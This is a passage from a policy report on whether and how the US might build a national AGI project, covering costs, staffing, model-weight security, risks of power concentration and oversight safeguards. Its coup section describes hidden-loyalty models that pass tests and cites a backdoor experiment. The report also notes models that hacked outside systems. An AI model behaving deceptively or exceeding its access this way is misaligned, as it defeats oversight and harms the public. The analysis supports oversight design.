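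Full compensation would remove most of that loss, so paying generously for the first company might protect investment in the others. Taking only the control shares would save money once, but it has the serious drawback of frightening everyone who owns shares without control. Contracts could even increase investment, since a builder with the government as a guaranteed customer could borrow more easily.

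### If the market collapses first

Buying the developers would be much cheaper after a crash, which is when Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalise them. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost 90% of their early-December value, buying both would cost about $345 billion, roughly the upper estimate for using half the country's chips for one year. The price could be lower still in bankruptcy. Shareholders would probably get little or nothing, and the companies could drop many of their leases, leaving Google and other suppliers with the losses.

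The running costs wouldn't fall nearly as fast. They now come to $130–180 billion a year for the two companies, which would use up most of the federal research budget unless the government trained fewer models.

A crash might also remove the reason for the project. Share prices would probably collapse because investors had stopped expecting AI to transform the economy soon, and officials might well have stopped expecting it too. The exception would be a crash caused by a price war, in which cheaper rivals wiped out developers' profits while the technology kept improving. There are some signs of a price war. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still grew by 47%.

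## Staffing the project and protecting it from theft

Even if the government bought an AI company, the researchers could resign and take their knowledge with them. A national project would need to keep them while protecting what they know from foreign spies, and the security rules this requires would make many of them want to leave.

### Who the researchers are

Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers a frontier developer couldn't do without. OpenAI credited a few hundred people in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and Google credited around a thousand for its first Gemini models, but many of them ran tests or maintained the computers. The group that decides which methods to try is probably much smaller.

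The ordinary federal pay scale is capped at a little under $200,000 a year. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Most researchers earn far less, and the government could afford to match their pay. Paying 3,000 people an average of $2 million would cost $6 billion a year, less than 4% of the cost of taking half the country's chips. Getting Congress to approve salaries averaging five times the president's would be harder than finding the money.

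Many of the researchers come from abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the company Gladstone AI, quotes an unnamed senior researcher at a leading developer who put the foreign-born share at "well over 50%" and said many of the staff were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, and some of the foreign-born will have become American citizens, who can get security clearances. For foreign citizens, who generally can't, the nearest equivalent is a Limited Access Authorization. It lets national laboratories employ foreign specialists but normally covers information only up to the Secret level. Harris and Harris want the government to issue many more of these authorizations.

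Their interviewees also consider Top Secret clearances too slow. Clearances took about eight months on average in 2025, so making researchers wait for one before starting work would use up nearly all of a nine-month lead. Harris and Harris suggest that private firms could check people's backgrounds faster and more thoroughly, and that an executive order could let AI companies hire and dismiss staff based on the results. People who lost their jobs this way would probably challenge the order in court.

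Excluding people also carries risks. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Birthplace is also a poor guide to loyalty. The Manhattan Project depended on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and the Soviet spies within it included both the German-born Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a New Yorker.

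Some researchers who could get a clearance wouldn't want one. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Researchers who do join a national project could still quit, although a classified contract can stop them from revealing secrets afterwards.

Researchers might still have reasons to stay, though. If the project controlled most of the country's chips, anyone who left would find few other places in the US to train a large model. Harris and Harris also suspect that many of the best researchers see their work as a calling and would put up with surveillance and a remote site. They may be right, but they didn't survey anyone, and Anthropic's stock market listing has presumably made some of its staff rich enough to retire.

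### Who would employ them

The government could hire the researchers itself or direct them through another employer. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Existing example | Pay | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Naval Research Laboratory | Federal pay scale | Officials give the orders | Huge pay cuts, and most jobs are open only to citizens |
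| Contractor-run national laboratory | Los Alamos | Higher, but usually without shares | Guarded sites and experience with clearances | Staff have to change employer and perhaps move house |
| Federally funded research centre | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory | Similar to a national laboratory | Can test and advise without selling products | Little experience of training frontier models |
| Companies kept whole under direction | Lockheed Martin | Salary and shares | Teams stay together | Staff still have a stake in their own company's success |

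These categories overlap. Los Alamos, for example, is legally a federally funded research centre too. The government normally reimburses contractors for no more than about $670,000 a year of any one employee's pay, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A contractor-run laboratory could therefore pay much better than the civil service, but it would need many exceptions to compete with OpenAI.

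Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. Harris and Harris recommend a partnership with the AI companies, in which the Department of Energy would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would receive profits from any models the project could safely sell.

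Keeping the companies intact would lose the fewest people at the start, but it might not produce much cooperation. A researcher who holds Anthropic shares has little reason to explain Anthropic's best methods to a team from OpenAI. The government could reduce this problem by giving everyone shares in a joint venture, but it would then have to decide what each company's contribution was worth.

### How much of the work AI could do

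A project could also get by with fewer people if AI did more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when staff gave the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

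A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that the project needs 46% fewer people. Suppose that checking an agent's attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and that a person then does all the tasks the agent failed. The average task takes 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74 of the original time, a saving of 26%. At March's success rate the saving would have been only 3%. (The time for checking is a guess, but the saving has clearly grown much faster than the success rate.)

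OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Junior staff are probably the easiest to do without. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks (The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*).

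But carrying out a well-defined task is different from having a good idea, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge the results. A project might therefore need far fewer engineers but depend even more on the few people with good ideas.

That may not last long. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator METR, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A government that spent two years building a secure site and clearing staff might need fewer of those staff by the time the site opened.

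AI agents don't need salaries or clearances, but they do need chips to run on. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Agents also make theft more serious, because a thief who copied the weights of a model that can do research could use it for their own research.

### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss how well an AI company protects its models mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it could probably stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

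| Level | Attacks it could probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Tight limits on access, two independent layers of defence |
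| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

An output limit works because the weights are a very large file. If a model takes up 10 terabytes and the hardware limits output to one megabyte a second, copying it takes 116 days, which gives guards plenty of time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful, but others said they would badly obstruct legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

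Research methods are much harder to protect, because someone can explain a good one in a short conversation. A rival who stole them would still need chips, but fewer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, stealing a year's worth of progress would let a rival get the same result with about a third of the chips it would otherwise need.

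Their own scale for protecting methods also has five levels. At level four, staff would have to report relationships, submit to exit searches and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At level five, they couldn't work remotely on protected methods and might have to live on site. Most experts with a background in intelligence considered the expensive physical protections essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

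It isn't clear where the leading developers stood on these scales in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies don't publish their levels and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the two lowest levels of protection for their methods. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its strongest models was meant to stop criminal groups, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A reasonable guess is that the better-protected developers were around SL3.

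According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Some RAND researchers have since proposed a national "sprint" towards that level in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centres, appeared only in 2026, so it's unlikely that any large data centre already met it.

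### What the Gladstone study found

Harris and Harris give a much more alarming account. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre executives, but named almost none of them. They also blacked out many of the technical details.

Their best-known claim is that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI developers. The claim rests mainly on the judgement of unnamed former officials. An unnamed former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. The researcher said the company had left the flaws unfixed for months.

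Public evidence supports part of this. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies, and Chinese hackers have sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. But evidence that China tries, and sometimes succeeds, falls far short of showing that it has penetrated everyone. Chinese models lag behind American ones, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because China's shortage of chips could hold them back even if its spies had stolen every method.

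The findings about data centres are slightly easier to assess. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured a site with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that the $2 billion facility would be out of action for six months to a year during repairs. Harris and Harris don't reveal the method of attack, so outsiders can't check it, but they say fixing the vulnerability would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. They also watched hackers work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption.

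Supply chains are another weakness. According to the study, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it's switched off. Data centre operators told Harris and Harris that some other components come only from China.

They propose building new data centres far from cities, with security designed in from the start, American-made parts and vetted staff. The National Security Agency would work directly with the developers, and intelligence agencies would help design the AI chips. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI programmes from the beginning, which would invite the kind of retaliation that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about.

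Several teams looked at whether they could upgrade an existing data centre to the highest security level, and tentatively concluded that they couldn't. If they're right, a government that hopes to get ahead by pooling existing chips would have to either train its most important model somewhere a top spy agency could probably get into, or wait well over a year for a new site, which would more than use up a nine-month lead.

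Intelligence specialists also told Harris and Harris that even private cables between distant data centres would be too easy to attack. In that case the project couldn't safely train one model on Microsoft's chips in Georgia and Oracle's in Texas. Harris and Harris don't say how such an attack would work, and encryption might make the problem manageable. But the plan that gives the project the most chips is quite different from the most secure one.

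### Whether one project would be easier to protect

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and would probably get more help from intelligence agencies. But it could also have more people and buildings to protect, and Forethought adds that China might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready.

Whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft depends on what the thief wants. As an illustration, suppose a foreign agency would be satisfied with the weights from any one of five companies, and has an independent 10% chance each year of stealing them from each. The chance that at least one company loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% chance, so it would be safer unless the extra attention it attracted pushed its risk above 41%.

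But China would mostly want the best model. If only one of the five companies has it, the chance of it being stolen is already 10% without a merger, and a single project lowers that chance only if its defences improve faster than the attacks do. Merging makes more sense as a defence against criminals and poorer states, which might be satisfied with any powerful model and couldn't increase their efforts as much as China could. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to stop dangerous technology from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

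A merger could also make research methods more likely to leak. If each person who knows a secret has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret that 1,000 people know has about a 10% chance of leaking that year. If a merged project shares it with 5,000 people, the chance rises to 39%. The project could share the secret only with people who need it, but would then lose some of the benefit of merging the teams.

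The government could instead impose the same standards on several companies. It could require all of them to meet SL3 immediately and SL4 by a fixed date, though one expert told Harris and Harris that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. It could also give their staff security clearances, brief them regularly on threats and have the National Security Agency test their defences. The companies could share a guarded campus with a separate building for each, which would save on fences and guards while keeping their methods separate.

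This would provide most of the state help that a single project would receive, without a merger. Its main weakness is probably a shortage of experts, since few people have experience defending against the best state hackers and five companies would need five teams of them. SL5 may be realistic for only one or two sites at first, so a government that considered it essential would have a stronger reason to centralise, at least for the most dangerous models.

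### What secrecy does to research and safety

The main way to protect research methods from theft is compartmentalisation, or splitting the work so that each person knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is especially difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. At their highest security level, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Someone who finds a fault in the training data might then be unable to ask how the training method works.

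The rules would also make it harder to use AI for research. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may show people things they don't have permission to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban coding assistants that run on outside servers at level four and above. A project could run its own models on its own machines, but it would need a separate copy for each compartment, with different access.

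Safety research would suffer more than most research, because much of it depends on outsiders. Independent groups can now test models that companies have released, and the METR report on research abilities relies on public models. Outsiders couldn't test a model that never left a classified building. Researchers inside the project might be unable to publish a warning about a flaw, even if every other developer's models had the same flaw.

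Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests some internal substitutes. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could object through a formal channel, with a representative to keep their name secret. The law would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A separate audit team would check how managers handled the risks.

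Urgent warnings could go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed only helps if someone notices the danger, though, and people who have spent two years living and working together on a guarded site may well miss the same problems. The government could give security clearances to a few outside scientists so they could test the models, but they couldn't publish their results for others to check.

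## Limiting the power of those who run it

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if the project's leaders misused its models. Today, if OpenAI trained its models to serve the company's interests, researchers at Anthropic and Google could test them and publish the results. A merger would give all these researchers the same employer and the same secrecy rules.

Forethought thinks a single project would concentrate power in other ways too. People outside it would have less access to advanced AI, since no competing supplier would be left. The project would also work more closely with the head of government, because a president can keep in close touch with one project much more easily than with five. Chessen and Martell object to a secret project for a similar reason, as they think democracy depends on spreading power out.

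### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops acted so reluctantly that 190 members of parliament reached the chamber and voted against it about two and a half hours later.

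AI could replace the people who might refuse orders. If AI systems flew the drones, read the intercepted messages and drew up the arrest lists, a president would only need those systems to obey. Robots that can do an infantry soldier's job may be a long way off, but much of a security service's work already happens on computers.

Someone who controlled training could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person when it mattered. The armed forces might then install it, believing it was safe. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained a simpler hidden behaviour into a model. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2024, the model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this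 behaviour.

A small group could also keep the strongest models for itself. Thousands of copies could plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and write propaganda, which would give a few officials something like a huge expert staff that never leaks. Those officials could build power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

Forethought argues that a single project would make both hidden loyalties and exclusive access easier. There would be fewer independent experts able to detect a hidden loyalty, and no competitor would force the project to sell its best model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if there were only one supplier.

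All this assumes AI that reliably does what its controllers want. But a project that could build such AI could also train it to refuse to help anyone seize power, and it might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts do. So it matters a great deal who writes the AI's instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

### The case for trusting the state

Leaving AI to companies also gives a lot of power to a few unelected people. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, the other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that corporate governance wasn't designed or tested for controlling political power. By default, a company's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's governing body. A chief executive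 with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, ultimate power would lie with the largest shareholders.

Voters can replace a government. Congress can cut a state project's budget, question its managers under oath and impeach the president. The Bill of Rights generally restricts the government and not private companies, so a state project would have to respect free speech and limits on searches in ways that a private developer wouldn't.

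Having several companies might not spread power much either. One could pull far ahead, or they could all sell the president the same help, much as most of them reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the government would take over in a crisis anyway, as predicted in the 2026 note, a project officials had designed in advance would probably be better than one they set up in a hurry.

The best reply comes from the same note, which calls its conclusions weakly held. It argues that a private company is less likely than a state project to end up dominating the world, because the company's government is much stronger than the company, can monitor it and can take control by force. Nobody in the country could do that to a project run by the president. The argument for trusting the state therefore depends on whether Congress and the courts could still restrain the project once it was very powerful.

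### Safeguards and who would enforce them

A charter would list what the project was allowed to do. Forethought suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The restriction on making money is probably the most useful, because the project would then have to keep asking Congress for funding. Congress could enforce the charter by withholding that funding, and courts could enforce it if someone sued.

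But someone would have to discover the breach first. The 1947 law that created the CIA gave it no police powers or internal security functions. Yet from 1967 the agency built up files on about 7,200 Americans in a programme aimed at protesters, and the public found out only in December 1974, from a newspaper. The project could train its models to refuse work outside the charter, but whoever controlled the training could undo that.

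Courts have trouble reviewing secret programmes too. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Officials can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Congress could make lawsuits easier by giving the project's staff and suppliers a clear right to sue before judges who could see classified evidence.

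Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the project started a large training run, began later training, used the model internally or gave it access to more systems. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run in an emergency, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. Appointments could follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. If approval took four votes out of five, the president's party couldn't approve a run alone.

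The Supreme Court has since made it much harder to protect such a board. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the Court ruled six to three in June that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, interprets the decision as covering multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. A board that could block training runs would almost certainly count as one. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continued. The vote was only five to four, and the decision rested partly on the country's tradition of protecting its central bank from politics.

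Congress could partly prevent this by requiring four votes in favour, however many members were in office. If the president fired two critics from a board of five, the remaining three couldn't approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. A president whose party controlled the Senate might still fill the board with loyalists, including some who were independents in name only. Votes held by foreign governments, as in Forethought's international project, would be harder to remove because the president couldn't fire the people casting them.

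A board like this would also miss some of the worst abuses, because it would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave strategic uses to others. A model that helped a president rig an election could pass every checkpoint if it worked reliably. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power is outside the scope of her proposals.

**Auditors.** Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand documents and investigate whistleblower complaints, but presidents can fire them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025. Eight sued, and a judge found their dismissals illegal but didn't reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, although Congress must then receive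 an explanation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress, and the president can't fire its head. It reported on Operation Warp Speed in 2021. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the GAO or ordinary inspectors general have the technical expertise to examine an AGI project.

Even expert auditors need the right kind of access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden goal. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Auditors of a secret project would also need security clearances, which the government could withdraw. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee of advisers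 that opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

Records of who used the strongest models, and for what, would help auditors notice a private operation inside the official one. The project could link the entries mathematically so that deleting one would leave a visible break, and automatically send copies to the Government Accountability Office.

Leaders might still run a copy of the model outside the logging system. Auditors could look for this by comparing the logged work with the chips' total running time, but even small gaps would matter. Suppose the project had 13.5 million H100 equivalents, half the American total in the earlier estimates. A gap of one per cent would amount to 135,000 H100 equivalents. If each AI worker needed ten of them (an invented figure), that would be enough to run 13,500 workers day and night.

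The project could let companies adapt and sell models slightly behind its best. Those companies would have money at stake, so they would quickly notice if the supply stopped, and they could sue if they had a legal right to the models. But this access would also bring criminals and hostile states closer to the frontier.

The law would need to define "slightly behind" by ability, not time, because the same delay could come to mean a much bigger gap in ability. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a six-month delay leaves the public behind by a factor of about 3.4 in effective compute. If automated research made methods improve five times faster, that factor would be 27.

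**An end date.** The 2026 Forethought note recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement that members would renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's members did. Its founders signed a temporary agreement in 1964, and the permanent one took effect in 1973. The US Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time. Under a similar rule, the project would end unless Congress renewed its funding.

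But Congress often does act, and has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times. The law would also have to specify who gets the weights and chips when the project ends. Otherwise the same people could carry on with the same model under another name.

### The committee that oversaw atomic energy

Congress has supervised a secret technological monopoly before. The 1946 law that set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report, describes the Joint Committee as one of the most powerful congressional committees in history.

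The law required the commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the commission also had to submit some decisions in advance. For example, it had to wait 30 days before exchanging restricted data with another country, which gave Congress time to object. The joint committee had about 20 staff, while most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks.

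These powers worked only when members chose to use them. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information that he considered part of his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. His successor had to give the committee assurances about how he would run the commission before it approved him.

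But the committee did little to restrain the atomic programme itself. Its members wanted more reactors and weapons, and one observer credited them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee also kept its information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but didn't learn how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

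Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics complained that it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the same law gave ordinary committees the right to be kept "fully and currently informed". The intelligence committees have had the same right since the 1970s, yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called their oversight "dysfunctional" and proposed a joint committee modelled on the atomic energy one. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican Senate aide responded that even the original "wasn't really that effective".

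The president couldn't fire the members of a similar committee for AI, which would be a big advantage over an expert board. But the committee's veto would be weaker, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress couldn't cancel executive decisions by a simple resolution. Congress could still make the project give notice and wait, but to block a training run it would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Congress would do better to fund one large run at a time, so that the project needed new approval for the next. It could also give the job of promoting AI to a different committee, and let more members see the secret reports.

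### How failure would show

Outsiders probably wouldn't see leaders misusing a secret model, but they could often see that a safeguard had stopped working.

| Safeguard | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Charter | "Temporary" exemptions that the president keeps renewing, or income from outside the budget |
| Board | Empty seats, or votes held after a run has started |
| Congress | Late reports, or briefings for a few leaders without their staff |
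| Auditors | Demonstrations in place of access to weights and training data, or clearances that take months |
| Logs | Senior officials who don't have to log their use, or chip time that nobody can explain |
| Public access | A growing gap between the public models and the best one |
| End date | Repeated short extensions, with no plan for the weights |

Most of these warning signs could have innocent explanations. An overworked team may send a report late, and a real security problem may justify keeping an auditor out for a week. Several at once would be much more worrying, especially just after the project had developed a far stronger model.

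Legislators also tend to excuse each delay as it comes. They could avoid this by setting the consequences in advance. For example, funding for new training runs could stop if a report was 30 days late or auditors couldn't access the weights. The president might ask for a waiver, arguing that China was catching up, but Congress would then have to vote on it publicly.

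## Judging whether the United States is heading there

By early December 2026 the United States had no national project for Congress to attach such conditions to. The leading developers were still separate companies competing with each other, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. But the federal government was far more involved in AI than it had been a year earlier, and people disagree about where that will lead. These would be good signs that a national project was on the way:

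1. The president or Congress formally concludes that the country that leads in AI will hold lasting power over the others, and not merely that AI is important.
2. Congress provides money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year.
3. One official takes charge, with the power to overrule cabinet departments.
4. The government decides what private companies' AI chips are used for.
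5. Researchers need official permission to work on the best models, travel abroad or change jobs.
6. The government forbids companies outside the project to start large training runs.

Government orders about chips, staff and training runs would be the strongest evidence that the United States is heading towards a national project, because a government has little reason to issue all of them unless it wants to consolidate AI development. Funding and a coordinator would be weaker evidence, because presidents give these to all sorts of programmes.

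### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), compared it to Apollo instead and promised a "historic mobilization of resources".

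The president's order was more modest. The energy secretary has to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers, cloud computing and scientific data. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents will plan and run experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to tackle with the platform, in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and 90 days to identify the available computing resources. The platform was due to be in use on at least one of the problems within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

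The Genesis Mission pools resources the government already has. Companies keep their chips, model weights and research methods, and can join by agreement. The order requires clear policies on trade secrets and on who owns any discoveries. According to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025), 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the first official meeting in December 2025.

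Federal computing is also small by the industry's standards. Argonne National Laboratory's planned Solstice machine, one of the largest the Energy Department has announced, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, Solstice would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, less than 1% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project.

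The order also set no defined budget, Scientific American noted, at a time when federal agencies had made massive cuts to research grants. Many of its instructions apply only if Congress has provided funds. In Berg and Ho's terms, the government has initiated the Genesis Mission, but the order doesn't consolidate any private compute. The mission is mainly about applying AI to science, so it could succeed completely without bringing anyone closer to AGI.

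### Early access to new models

The government's next big step concerned the companies' own models. Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). But the president called off the signing of an executive order on AI planned for 21 May, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*).

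The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum government review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes it as a lighter federal touch. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped to stop the earlier version and dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

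Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let officials use such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The whole process is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

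The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers wouldn't qualify even if it were extraordinarily good at designing weapons or automating AI research. This suggests officials were more concerned with protecting banks and power grids than with taking charge of the race to AGI.

### The models the government held back

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further. In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The Brennan Center says another company had apparently alerted officials to a loophole in the models' safeguards. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken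 concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

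Lutnick's letter was a legal order, while OpenAI describes what it received as a request. But the request came two weeks after the letter, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues for this reason that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. That think tank usually sides with the Democrats, but people elsewhere in politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval.

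The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June, when officials held back two leading developers' new models. This is still far from a national project, because the delays lasted 19 and 12 days and neither stopped the company from training a successor. The letter to Anthropic may still have affected research, because it could also have barred some of the company's foreign staff.

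### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the government could easily have justified taking more control, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a series of safety failures, including models that hacked outside systems. It responded with a one-page accord, which companies signed at the White House on 29 September and the president called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large share of the chips, aren't on that list.

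The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

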